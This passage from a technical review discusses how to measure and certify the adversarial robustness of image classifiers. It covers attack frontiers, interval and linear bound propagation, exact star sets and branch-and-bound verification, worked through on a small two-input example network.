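| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16, adversarially trained | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10, ordinarily trained | 94.78% | 0.0% |
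| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | MeanSparse WideResNet-70-16 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | MeanSparse Swin-L | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The last two networks also use MeanSparse, so their scores are probably somewhat too high. The leaderboard also omits some strong models. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports 71.0% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack for a billion-parameter network trained on a billion images. In July 2026, Bunzel found no model newer than 2024 on the leaderboard.

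The ordinary WideResNet has slightly higher clean accuracy than the best defended one but no measured robustness. Ordinary networks do badly under ℓ1 attacks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Shirian and colleagues attacked a standard ResNet-50 with an ℓ1 budget of 20 and succeeded on 89.7% of the images the network had classified correctly.

### Whole curves for thirty defended models

A leaderboard score is one point on a robustness curve. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, measured the whole curve for 30 defended models, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each model and norm (ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞). They used seven minimum-norm attacks, including a new version of PGD that adjusts its own radius. They ran each attack untargeted and also aimed it at each of the nine most likely wrong classes, and they restarted most attacks from five random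 points. Each run could make up to 1,000 queries (forward or backward passes through the network).

For every image they kept the smallest distance that any run had found. The resulting curve is the *attack frontier*, the lowest curve the pool can produce for that model. To score a single attack a against it, they compute the area under the attack's curve:

AUREC(a) = ∫ ρ_a(ε) dε, from 0 to ε_min

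where ε_min is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. A stronger attack leaves a smaller area. The *Attack Optimality Index* turns this into a score between 0 and 1:

AOI(a) = (ρ(0)·ε_min − AUREC(a)) / (ρ(0)·ε_min − AUREC(frontier))

Here ρ(0) is clean accuracy, so ρ(0)·ε_min is the area that would remain if the attack never succeeded. Suppose network A's five distances (0, 3, 5, 9 and 14) are the frontier, and a weaker attack returns 0, 3, 6, 10 and 15. With ρ(0) = 0.8 and ε_min = 14, the full area is 11.2. Counting only distances up to 14, the frontier leaves 6.2 and the weaker attack leaves 6.6. The weaker attack therefore removes 4.6 and the frontier removes 5.0, so the attack's index is 4.6/5.0, or 0.92.

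Running the entire pool on every new model would take a lot of computation, so Scionis and colleagues built ensembles that need less. They built them step by step on 17 of the models, each time giving more queries to whichever attack raised the average index most per extra query, and tested them on the other 13. With 12,000 queries per image, the ensemble came at least as close to the frontier as AutoAttack on all 13 models under ℓ1, 12 under ℓ2 and 10 under ℓ∞. AutoAttack gives only one point per run, so its curves in this comparison join points at ten budgets with straight lines.

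AutoAttack did better at the standard budgets. Under ℓ∞, the ensemble matched or beat it on only 5 of the 13 models, and AutoAttack left robust accuracy 0.2 points lower on average. Under ℓ2, the ensemble matched or beat it on all 13. The largest difference was on an ImageNet model at an ℓ2 budget of 3.0, where AutoAttack left 20.3% robust accuracy and the ensemble left 15.5%. The customary ℓ∞ scores therefore look fairly tight against this pool of attacks, but some ImageNet ℓ2 scores do not.

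The same paper ranks defences with a second frontier. For each image it takes the largest distance that any of the models achieves, as if one imaginary model were as good as the best real one on every image. The *Defense Optimality Index* divides a model's area by the area under this *defence frontier*, with both areas running up to the budget where the defence frontier reaches zero:

DOI(f) = AUREC(f) / AUREC(defence frontier)

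For networks A and B, the larger distances are 0, 3, 10, 10 and 14, with a mean of 7.4. A scores 6.2/7.4, or 84%, and B scores 81%. Among the real models, the best ℓ∞ scores were 87.7% on CIFAR-10 and 83.9% on ImageNet.

Rankings under one norm carried over poorly to the others. The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first under ℓ∞ ranked 13th under ℓ0, 14th under ℓ1 and 16th under ℓ2. A model trained against ℓ1 attacks ranked in the top three under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2, but 16th under ℓ∞.

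Both indices depend on which attacks and defences are in the pools. A stronger attack would lower the attack frontier, and a new defence could raise the defence frontier and reduce every other model's score. The attack pool contains only white-box, gradient-based attacks, so the indices can badly overrate a defence that hides its gradients. AutoAttack is less prone to this error because it includes Square Attack, which does not use gradients.

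### What crossing curves do to a ranking

Robustness curves often cross, as those of A and B do, so which of two networks ranks higher can depend on the budget. Scionis and colleagues recomputed AutoAttack's rankings at ten budgets per norm. Across these budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places under ℓ∞.

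The rankings are more stable than these counts suggest. Six of the CIFAR-10 models have robust accuracies between 64.2% and 67.3% at ℓ2 0.5, so a shift of a few points can move a model several places. With 1,000 images, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 1.6 points. At very small budgets, the ranking is also close to the ranking by clean accuracy, so it is not surprising that it differs from the ranking at 8/255. The paper found only one pair of models whose ℓ∞ curves cross beyond the standard budget, which suggests that most of the ℓ∞ reordering happens below it.

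Robustness curves can cross even when one model leads by a wide margin at a smaller budget. At ℓ2 0.5, one CIFAR-10 model trained only against ℓ∞ attacks kept 70.3% accuracy, while another trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together kept 58.9%. The second model overtook the first at larger budgets, and its area score was slightly higher, at 60.4% against 59.5%. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) includes a crossing under ℓ∞ between two ResNet-18 networks trained by different methods. One led by 49.12% to 48.89% at 8/255 but trailed by 16.30% to 18.77% at 16/255, so choosing by the standard score at 8/255 would give the less robust network at the larger budget.

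There are still good reasons to report robustness at a fixed budget. Siedel and colleagues, who prefer distances, grant that accuracies at one budget under one attack are easy to compare. A shared budget also lets researchers concentrate their adaptive attacks on the same target, and such attacks have led to corrections of the leaderboard more than once. A user who knows how much an adversary can change an image needs the robust accuracy at that budget. The area under the curve avoids the choice of a single budget, but it gives equal weight to every budget in the range. Near the top of the range, a change may be large enough to alter the image's true class, so robustness there is of doubtful value. Reporting the whole curve with the standard budget marked on it would allow easy comparison and also show robustness at other budgets.

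Comparing two measured curves can rank the models wrongly at any budget, because each is only an upper bound on the model's true curve. This limits a suggestion by Scionis and colleagues to reject a new defence early if an attack with few queries already puts its curve wholly below that of an established model. More queries can only lower the new model's curve, but a stronger attack might lower the established model's curve even further. MeanSparse similarly lost first place to a network that had scored lower under AutoAttack.

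### Mean distance and the CLEVER score

The mean distance captures differences that robust accuracy at a single budget misses. Siedel and colleagues compare a classifier that withstands changes just short of the budget on every image with one that withstands no change at all. Both have a robust accuracy of 0% at that budget, but their mean distances are far apart. However, a few very robust images can raise the mean while most images stay fragile, and if an attack finds no fooling change for some images, the mean can't be computed without an arbitrary cap on their distances. The robustness curve needs no cap because those images count as robust at every budget tested.

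The CLEVER score estimates a lower bound on the size of the smallest fooling change without running an attack. If the margin changes by at most L per unit of distance near the image, the adversary needs a change of at least margin/L to bring it to zero. To estimate L, CLEVER draws batches of random points around the image, measures how steep the margin is at each point and keeps the steepest value from each batch. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution, a standard model for the largest values in samples, to those values and takes the upper end of the distribution as L.

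Margin/L is a guaranteed lower bound on the distance only if L is the true value rather than an estimate. If the sample misses a steep region, the estimate is too small and the network looks more robust than it is. Suppose an image has a single pixel, with no limits on its value, and the margin starts at 1. The margin changes by 1 per unit of distance everywhere except between 0.400 and 0.401, where it falls at a rate of 1,000. The label changes just after 0.4, but a thousand random points within distance 1 all miss the drop about 61% of the time, and CLEVER then gives a distance of 1.0.

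Siedel and colleagues paired CLEVER scores with attack distances, hoping to bracket the smallest change that would fool the classifier on each image. The attacks worked well, but CLEVER performed worse than they expected, and they consider only the attack distance a trustworthy bound.

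## Bounding the outputs an adversary can reach

To prove that no allowed image gets a wrong label, a program can compute an *enclosure*, a simply shaped set guaranteed to contain every reachable output, and check it for wrong labels. This avoids testing every allowed image. The enclosure usually also contains outputs that no allowed image produces. If any of those has a wrong label, the proof fails, even though the network may be robust.

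For a single rival class, a lower bound on the margin is enough. A method *certifies* a budget when its lower bound at that budget is positive. The two-input network is a convenient test because its smallest margin at budget ε is known to be 1.5 − 2ε, so the adversary succeeds just above ε = 0.75.

### Interval propagation

The cheapest enclosure stores a range for each neuron, as a centre μ and a radius r. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, pass these ranges through the network one layer at a time. For a layer with weights W and constants b, the new values are

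μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r

where |W| is W with every weight replaced by its absolute value. At a ReLU, the program applies the function to both ends of the range. The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

Two logits' ranges may overlap even when one logit is always higher, so comparing the ranges can lose information. Gowal and colleagues therefore merge the subtraction of one logit from the other into the last layer and bound the resulting margin directly.

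In the two-input network, the margin is ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 1.5 and the starting point is (1, 0). Both ReLU inputs have centre 1 and radius 2ε. Up to ε = 0.5 neither can be negative, so the ReLUs change nothing and the lower bound is

(1 − 2ε) − (1 + 2ε) + 1.5 = 1.5 − 4ε

This is positive only below ε = 0.375, half the true threshold. The gap arises because interval propagation ignores that both ReLUs share the same inputs. The first ReLU's input is smallest when x₁ = 1 − ε, while the second's is largest when x₁ = 1 + ε, and x₁ can't take both values at once. The pairs of ReLU inputs that can occur fill a diamond, but interval propagation uses the square around it, which has twice the area.

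### Zonotopes

A *zonotope* represents each neuron's value as a centre plus a weighted sum of variables e₁, e₂ and so on, each between −1 and 1. All neurons use the same variables, which keeps track of the inputs they share. For the two-input network, x₁ = 1 + εe₁ and x₂ = εe₂, so the ReLU inputs are 1 + εe₁ + εe₂ and 1 + εe₁ − εe₂. Up to ε = 0.5, subtracting the second from the first cancels e₁ and leaves a margin of 1.5 + 2εe₂, whose minimum is exactly 1.5 − 2ε.

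A zonotope therefore loses no accuracy in weighted sums. It loses accuracy when a ReLU is *unstable*, meaning that the computed range of its input, from l to u, includes both negative and positive numbers. In the example, both ReLUs have l = 1 − 2ε and u = 1 + 2ε, so they are unstable when ε > 0.5. The graph of the ReLU bends at zero, so no straight line matches it over the whole range. A common remedy is to enclose the graph between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l) and add a new variable for the position between them.

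The enclosure is too large because the new variable can take any value regardless of the input, while the real position between the lines depends on the input. The lower bound on the margin falls to 1 − 2ε + 1/(4ε), which reaches zero at about ε = 0.683. Each unstable ReLU also adds a variable that the program must carry through all later layers.

### Linear bounds on each ReLU

CROWN, introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), stores one line below each ReLU and one above it, and adapts both to the neuron's range. For an unstable ReLU the lines are

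αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

where α may be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. The lower line passes through the bend.

Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, set out the calculation, which works backwards from the output. The program replaces each ReLU's output with the lower line if its coefficient in the expression being bounded is positive, and with the upper line if the coefficient is negative. It then multiplies by the weights of the layer before and repeats. At the first layer, this gives a linear function of the pixel values that never exceeds the margin. The dual norm gives the function's minimum over a norm ball, as for a linear classifier.

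Applied to the two-input network above ε = 0.5, this gives

g ≥ α(x₁ + x₂) − [u/(u − l)] · (x₁ − x₂ − l) + 1.5

The minimum depends on the slope α. With α = 0 it is 0.5 − 2ε, which is no better than interval bounds, and certification fails as soon as the ReLUs become unstable. With α = 1 it is 2 − 3ε, which certifies up to ε ≈ 0.667. The best choice is α = u/(u − l), because x₁ then cancels again. The minimum is then 1 − 2ε + 1/(4ε), and setting it to zero gives 8ε² − 4ε − 1 = 0. The positive root is (1 + √3)/4, so this slope certifies up to ε ≈ 0.683.

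| Budget ε | Interval lower bound | Best linear lower bound | True smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.375 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | −0.70 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | −1.00 | −0.17 | 0 |
| 1 | −1.50 | −0.75 | −0.50 |

A later version, α-CROWN, uses gradients to search for good slopes. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports that α-CROWN's bounds are competitive with those from linear programming and that the method still runs efficiently on graphics processors.

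The zonotope did equally well here only because the best lower line is parallel to the upper one. In other networks a different slope may be better, and CROWN can use it. But a zonotope covers all the logits in one forward pass, while CROWN's backward calculation bounds one margin at a time. CROWN also needs the ranges l and u of every hidden neuron before it can choose the lines. If those ranges come from interval propagation, they are loose, which makes the lines looser too.

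### Exact sets

The program can close the remaining gap between 0.683 and 0.75 by splitting the set at each unstable ReLU. The ReLU's output equals its input on the part where the input is positive, and is zero on the other part. Both cases are linear, so neither adds approximation error.

One representation that allows this is the *star set*. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, define it as all points

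c + α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m, where Pα ≤ q

Here c is a centre, the v's are directions, the α's are variable coefficients (unrelated to CROWN's slope), and Pα ≤ q is a set of linear constraints on them. A zonotope is the special case in which the constraints only limit each coefficient to an interval. To split a star at a ReLU, the program copies it, adds the constraint "input at least zero" to one copy and "input at most zero" to the other, and sets the neuron's value to zero in the second. Checking whether a ReLU is unstable normally requires solving linear programs, which takes longer as directions and constraints accumulate.

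In the two-input network, the two ReLUs divide the square of allowed inputs into three pieces when ε is between 0.5 and 1. On the piece where both ReLUs are active, the margin is 2x₂ + 1.5. At ε = 0.75, the minimum margin on that piece is zero, and the margin is no lower on the other pieces. Above ε = 1 there are four pieces, the most that two ReLUs can produce.

The exact method of Yang and colleagues instead uses a *face lattice*, which lists a set's corners and records which corners, edges and higher-dimensional faces belong to which. A weighted sum moves the corners and leaves the record unchanged. At a ReLU, the program checks the sign of the ReLU's input at each corner and splits the set if both signs occur. The method needs no linear program, but the number of corners can be enormous. The set of inputs an adversary can reach is a cube with 8 corners if they control the three colour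 values of one pixel, and a hypercube with 2^3,072 corners if they control a whole CIFAR-10 image.

With either representation, a layer of n ReLUs can split one set into as many as 2^n pieces. Yang and colleagues' computation for a single pixel took 49 seconds at a budget of 0.02 and 2,930 seconds at 0.10. *Hybrid zonotopes* avoid listing the pieces by adding two-valued variables. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) finds that the size of this description grows only in proportion to the number of unstable ReLUs. However, each two-valued variable still doubles the number of possible combinations, which a program has to search when it checks the set for a wrong label. The paper therefore also replaces some ReLUs with the triangle between the lower and upper lines, but warns that doing so everywhere tends to make the enclosure too loose.

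### Why the enclosure outgrows the true set

Raising the budget widens the range of every neuron, which makes more ReLUs unstable and loosens the lines that bound those already unstable. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) measures the error at one ReLU as the area between these lines and the ReLU's graph. The part above the graph is a triangle of area |l|u/2. For each ReLU in the two-input network, this area is (4ε² − 1)/2, which is 0 at ε = 0.5, 1.5 at ε = 1 and 7.5 at ε = 2.

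The error in the final bound grows more slowly than this area. It equals 0.5 − 1/(4ε), so it never exceeds 0.5. But this network has only one hidden layer, and both its ReLUs become unstable at the same budget. In a deep network, the excess from one layer widens the ranges in the next, which makes more ReLUs there unstable.

Yang and colleagues' one-pixel test on 100 CIFAR-10 images shows how fast the loss can grow, because the results can be compared with the exact answer. The table shows how many images each method proved safe.

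| Method | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes (DeepZono) | 76 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear bounds (DeepPoly) | 75 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear bounds plus constraints linking several ReLUs (RefinePoly) | 77 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact face lattices | 78 | 35 | 13 | 5 |

At the smallest budget, the approximate methods miss between one and three of the 78 safe images. At a budget of 0.05, the zonotopes miss all 35 safe images. The exact computation did not finish on every image at the two largest budgets, so the true counts of safe images at those budgets may be slightly higher. The exact computation was feasible only because the adversary controlled a single pixel.

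The shape of the allowed set also affects how tight the bounds are. Under an ℓ2 budget, the first layer's inputs fill a ball, and the corners of a box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. In 784 dimensions, they are 28 times as far. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish this *geometric loss*, which comes from storing too large a set, from *functional loss*, which comes from using poor linear bounds on that set. They show that α-CROWN has no functional loss on its boxes, so its loss comes from the boxes.

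The new method represents each layer's inputs as an ellipsoid that the weights have stretched and rotated. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 63.5% of images correctly under a PGD attack with an ℓ2 budget of 32/255. At that budget, α-CROWN certified 0.5% of images and the new method certified 39.5%. The new method took about 25 seconds per image, compared with 2.5 for α-CROWN. All the methods gave similar average margin bounds at small budgets, but α-CROWN's fell much faster as the budget rose.

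Depth has a similar effect. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, analyse networks that consist only of weighted sums, where the exact ranges have a formula. For weight matrices W₁ to W_L and an ℓ∞ budget ε, the radii are

exact: |W_L ⋯ W₁| ε    intervals: |W_L| ⋯ |W₁| ε

Here ε is a vector whose entries all equal the budget. In the exact version, positive and negative paths from a pixel to an output can cancel before the program takes absolute values. Interval propagation takes absolute values at every layer, so they cannot cancel. For example, the two-input network's first layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Applying it twice gives 2x₁ and 2x₂, so the true radius doubles, but the interval radius quadruples. After ten such layers, the intervals are 32 times too wide.

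Mao and colleagues define *tightness* as the ratio of the exact radius to the interval radius. They prove that tightness falls exponentially with depth and polynomially with width in networks with random starting weights.

Interval propagation misses cancellation between neurons, and ReLUs don't restore it. Marzari and colleagues work through a network with two inputs, ranging over [−2, 2] and [−1, 3], and two hidden layers of two ReLUs each. The output actually ranges from −33 to 18.89, but interval propagation gives a range of −56 to 32.

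### Networks trained for tight bounds

How loose the bounds are depends partly on the network, so training can tighten them. Gowal and colleagues computed interval bounds during training and penalised the network when its worst-case logits gave the wrong label. They raised the budget gradually from zero because training on the full budget from the start was unstable. The resulting networks had much tighter interval bounds than ordinarily trained ones. An exact solver with a time limit then proved the networks robust on 91.95% of MNIST test images at ℓ∞ 0.3 and 32.04% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255.

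The analysis by Mao and colleagues explains both the success of interval training and its drawback. In a two-layer network of weighted sums, intervals are exact only if all paths from any one input to any one output have the same sign. The two-input network violates this condition because x₁ reaches the margin by one positive and one negative path. If the combined weights form a d × d matrix without zeros, the condition leaves only 2d − 1 of its d² signs free, or 19 of 100 when d = 10. Such a network can represent far fewer functions, which helps explain why interval-trained networks have low accuracy on clean images.

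In experiments with ReLU networks, interval training made the interval bounds almost as tight as possible, while training methods that didn't use interval bounds barely changed their tightness. An adversarially trained network can therefore be robust and still have useless interval bounds.

Other kinds of training favour other bounds. Some of the networks in Chiu and colleagues were trained to have a small Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change per unit of input change. On one such MNIST network at ℓ2 0.3, multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants certified 77% of images, while α-CROWN certified none. The network's accuracy under PGD was 84%. Multiplying the constants certified no images on the networks without this training.

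### What each kind of estimate can prove

An enclosure is an *over-approximation* because it contains every reachable output and possibly more. An *under-approximation* contains only reachable outputs and may leave some out. If an over-approximation contains no misclassified outputs, then no perturbation within the budget can cause a misclassification, whereas a single misclassified output in an under-approximation proves that some perturbation does.

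| Estimate | If it contains no wrong label | If it contains a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Over-approximation | no wrong class is reachable | nothing follows |
| Under-approximation | nothing follows | a wrong class is reachable |
| Exact set | no wrong class is reachable | a wrong class is reachable |
| Set estimated from samples | wrong labels are probably rare | nothing follows, unless a sampled image itself has the wrong label |

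Yang and colleagues turn their exact method into an under-approximation by keeping both halves of a split only at the neurons that most affect the output. At other neurons, the program keeps the half with more corners and discards the other. With 1% of neurons treated exactly, the computation at a budget of 0.10 took 5.2 seconds and produced 143 pieces, compared with more than 2.7 million for the exact set. Every point in those pieces is an output the network can produce, so the method can be used as an attack.

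Marzari and colleagues combine sampling with linear bounds. They run the network on random allowed inputs and use each hidden neuron's observed range in place of its computed range. The narrower ranges give tighter linear bounds, which certify budgets up to 3.62 times those of worst-case methods. However, the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence, at least 99% in their experiments. A rare input may push a neuron outside its observed range, and the bounds are then invalid for that input.

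### NNV3

NNV3, presented in September 2026, is the latest version of a MATLAB toolbox that computes star sets exactly or approximately. Tumlin and colleagues tested it on 25 MNIST images with a small residual network, a design in which some connections skip layers. NNV3 verified all 25 images at each ℓ∞ budget from 1/255 to 8/255. Its running time rose from 6.1 to 34.9 seconds over that range, while a commercial tool using DeepPoly verified the same images in about 10 seconds at every budget. The largest budget is about a tenth of the 0.3 usually used for MNIST.

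Tumlin and colleagues also report harder cases. For a classifier of four-frame MNIST videos, NNV3 verified 7 of 10 samples at each budget from 1/255 to 3/255, and its enclosures were too loose to decide the other three. On OVAL21, a benchmark of 30 problems for convolutional image classifiers, its approximate mode verified none. It found 10 violations, left 14 problems undecided and ran out of time on 6. NNV3 can't yet handle attention layers, which rules out vision transformers.

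For networks too large for a complete analysis, NNV3 has a probabilistic mode. It trains a simpler model to imitate the network, computes that model's reachable set, and enlarges the set to account for the model's errors on 9,230 random inputs. With at least 99.9% confidence over the choice of those inputs, a new random input has at least a 99.9% chance of producing an output inside the set. NNV3 used this mode to check three properties of TinyYOLO, an object detector, at a budget of 1/255, taking about two minutes for each.

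Tumlin and colleagues note that the set may omit some outputs, and an adversary can aim for those. In the two-input network at ε = 0.752, an adversary can reach the wrong class, but only from 0.09% of the allowed square, so a set that left out every wrong output could still meet the 99.9% requirement.

### Bounding the inputs that lead to an output

Linear bounds also work backward, from the correct label to its preimage, the set of inputs that get that label. If a linear function of the pixels never exceeds the margin, every input where the function is positive gets the correct label, so those inputs form an inner approximation of the preimage. If a linear function is never below the margin, the inputs where it is positive form an outer approximation.

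In the two-input network at ε = 1, the slope that gave the best worst-case bound, 0.75, yields g ≥ 1.5x₂ + 0.75. This proves that all inputs with x₂ ≥ −0.5 are safe, which is 75% of the allowed square. The true share is 91.4%. A slope of 1 gives g ≥ 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ + 0.75 and proves 78.6% safe, although its worst-case bound is lower. Björklund and colleagues therefore choose slopes to enlarge the region proven safe rather than to raise the worst-case bound. They then split on the sign of an unstable ReLU's input and bound each part separately. In the example, splitting on both ReLUs makes g linear on each part and recovers the 91.4%.

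PREMAP2 was tested on traffic-sign images with stickers of between 3 × 3 and 6 × 6 pixels. It had ten minutes to find an inner approximation, meaning a set of patterns all proved harmless, that covered at least 90% of the harmless patterns. It succeeded in 85% of cases for a fully connected network and 70% for a convolutional one, compared with 50% and 36% for its predecessor. The coverage is estimated from random samples rather than proved.

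## Proving that no wrong class is reachable

At a budget of 0.7, the two-input network labels every allowed input correctly, because its smallest margin is 0.1. But the best linear lower bound on that margin is −0.043, and a negative bound can't prove that every label is correct. A *verifier* is a program that tries to determine with certainty whether any allowed input is mislabeled, and the strongest verifiers continue the search for a proof when a single linear bound is inconclusive.

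### The question and its two answers

Verifying a network f on an image x with correct label y means deciding whether the allowed set, for a given norm and budget ε, contains any image x′ with f(x′) ≠ y. Any such image is a *counterexample*, which anyone can check by running the network once. If there are none, the verifier needs a proof that covers the whole allowed set. With ten classes, this means proving that nine margins, one for each rival class, stay positive throughout the set.

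A verifier is *sound* if the network is robust whenever the verifier reports that it is, and *complete* if it always reaches the right answer given enough time. Interval, zonotope and linear bounds are sound but incomplete, while attacks such as PGD can only find counterexamples.

### Why the problem is hard in the worst case

Deciding whether a wrong class is reachable is NP-complete for ReLU networks. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) credits this result to Katz and colleagues and to Sälzer and Lange.

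The easier half of the proof shows that a "yes" is quick to check. Fixing which ReLUs are on and which are off makes the network linear, so a linear program can efficiently decide whether any allowed image with that on-off pattern gets the wrong label.

The other half shows that the problem is at least as hard as 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to find true and false values that satisfy every clause. Wurm builds a network with one input per variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false. Pairs of ReLUs compute a value for "a" that rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0.5 to 1, and a value for "not a" that rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0.5 down to 0. For each clause, the network adds the three values and caps the sum at 1, then outputs the total over all m clauses. When every input is 0 or 1, this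 total is the number of satisfied clauses. Rounding other inputs to 0 or 1 never lowers the total.

This becomes a robustness question if the total is the wrong class's logit and the correct class has a constant logit of m − ½. The starting image is grey, with every value at 0.5, where the total is 0 and the label is correct. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, the adversary can produce every valid image, so the wrong class is reachable exactly when the formula can be satisfied. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore solve 3-SAT fast, which nobody knows how to do.

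The same network is easy to verify at a small budget. Below ε = 1/12, each of the three values in a clause stays under 1/6, so each clause contributes less than ½. The total therefore stays below m/2, which is never more than m − ½, so the network is safe for every formula. NP-completeness describes the worst case over all networks, images and budgets, and even a network built to be hard to verify can be easy to verify at some budgets.

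Proving safety means showing that no counterexample exists, and Wurm classes problems of this form as co-NP-complete. A counterexample is always short, but a proof of safety must sometimes be extremely long unless NP and co-NP are equal, which most researchers doubt.

These results don't show that networks trained on photographs are hard to verify. Wurm cites a result by Soltanalian that the worst-case hardness survives small random changes to every weight, so a little noise doesn't make the hard cases easy. But a contrived network with noise added is still contrived, so experiments have to determine how hard trained networks are to verify.

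### Handing the problem to a solver

One approach is to translate the network into constraints for a general-purpose solver. In *mixed-integer programming*, each unstable ReLU with input z between l and u and output v gets a variable a that must be 0 or 1:

v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ u·a, v ≤ z − l(1 − a)

Setting a = 1 forces v = z, and setting a = 0 forces v = 0. Stable ReLUs are already linear, so they don't need this variable. The solver minimises the margin under these constraints. To compute lower bounds quickly, it lets each a take fractional values, which replaces the ReLU's graph with the triangle between its lower and upper lines.

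*Satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) solvers instead set one ReLU after another to on or off and check whether any allowed input fits the choices so far. If none does, the solver records the conflicting choices and doesn't try them together again. In the two-input network at ε = 0.7, the two ReLUs can't both be off. That would require x₁ + x₂ < 0 and x₁ − x₂ < 0, and adding these gives x₁ < 0, but x₁ is at least 0.3. The verifier NeuralSAT also records conflicting choices, but it tests each combination with over-approximations of the network.

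### Branch-and-bound

Exact encodings become very slow on large networks. The most successful tools therefore alternate between cheap bounds and splitting, a method called *branch-and-bound*. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, describe the standard loop:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin. If it is positive, this part of the problem is safe.
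2. Otherwise, take the input where the bound is lowest and run the network on it. If the label is wrong, stop with a counterexample.
3. If the label is right, the bound has raised a false alarm. Choose an unstable ReLU, split the problem into the part where its input is positive and the part where it is negative, and return to step 1 for each.

The loop must end, because splitting on every ReLU leaves only linear problems, though their number can grow exponentially.

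At ε = 0.7, the linear bound on the two-input network is lowest along the edge x₂ = −0.7. Running the network at (1, −0.7) gives a margin of 0.1, so the alarm is false. The program then splits on the sign of x₁ − x₂:

- Where x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, the second ReLU outputs its input, and the first ReLU never outputs less than its input. The margin is therefore at least (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) + 1.5 = 2x₂ + 1.5, which is at least 0.1.
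- Where x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, the second ReLU outputs zero and the first can't be negative, so the margin is at least 1.5.

Both bounds are positive, which proves that the wrong class is out of reach. The program did not have to split on the first ReLU, although that ReLU is unstable too. If it had split on the sign of x₁ + x₂ first, the bound on the positive side would still have been −0.043, and the program would have needed another split. In a network with thousands of ReLUs, the order of splitting strongly affects the running time, and verifiers use rules of thumb to choose it.

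### The hard budgets lie in the middle

On the two-input network, how much work the program must do depends on the budget. Up to about 0.683, the linear bound gives a proof without splitting. From there to 0.75, the program has to split. Above 0.75, the point (1, −ε) is a counterexample, which the program can find on its first attempt.

Larger networks follow the same pattern, but the middle range is much wider and takes more computation. At a small budget, few ReLUs are unstable, and the bounds are tight enough to finish the proof. At a large budget, counterexamples are plentiful, and an attack usually finds one in seconds. In between, counterexamples are rare or absent, and many ReLUs are unstable. These loosen the bounds, and each one may double the number of parts.

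Zhang and colleagues used this pattern to collect hard problems. For each image, they searched ℓ∞ budgets between 0 and 16/255, starting in the middle. They raised the budget if a basic branch-and-bound verifier proved the image safe without splitting, and lowered it if the verifier found a counterexample without splitting. They kept the first budget at which the verifier had to split. This gave 690 problems on two MNIST and three CIFAR-10 networks. On more than half of them, the basic verifier had to examine between 50 and 1,000 parts.

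With 1,000 seconds per problem, the basic verifier solved 276 of the 690, α,β-CROWN (which adds branch-and-bound to α-CROWN) solved 307, NeuralSAT solved 343, and Zhang and colleagues' own method, Oliva, solved 539. Oliva uses the same bounds as the basic verifier but examines the parts most likely to contain a counterexample first. This ordering helps most when a counterexample exists. If the network is safe, every part needs a proof, so the order matters little. All the tools ran on an eight-core CPU, which is somewhat unfair to α,β-CROWN because it is designed for graphics processors.

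The tool ReluSplitter can make a network harder to verify by adding unstable ReLUs without changing the function the network computes. Every image keeps its logits, so the adversary's reach stays the same.

### Budgets counted in pixels

With an ℓ0 budget, the adversary may change a few pixels by any amount, and the verifier has to cover every choice of pixels. A 28 × 28 image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids listing them by splitting on where the changes are instead of on ReLUs.

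The method starts with a linear lower bound. To find the worst change of ε pixels for a linear function, the program computes how much each pixel could lower the function on its own and takes the ε largest effects. If the resulting bound is negative, the program divides the pixel sets into groups. It can do this by fixing one changed pixel at a time or by using a *covering design*, a small collection of larger sets that together contain every smaller one. For example, the sets {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} contain every pair from {1, 3, 7, 8}, so three bounds can replace six. If the bound still fails after the program has fixed all ε pixels, it passes the case to a mixed-integer solver.

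The table shows results for one fully connected MNIST network with 1,000 neurons. The network classified all 100 test images correctly, and each proof had a limit of 1,800 seconds.

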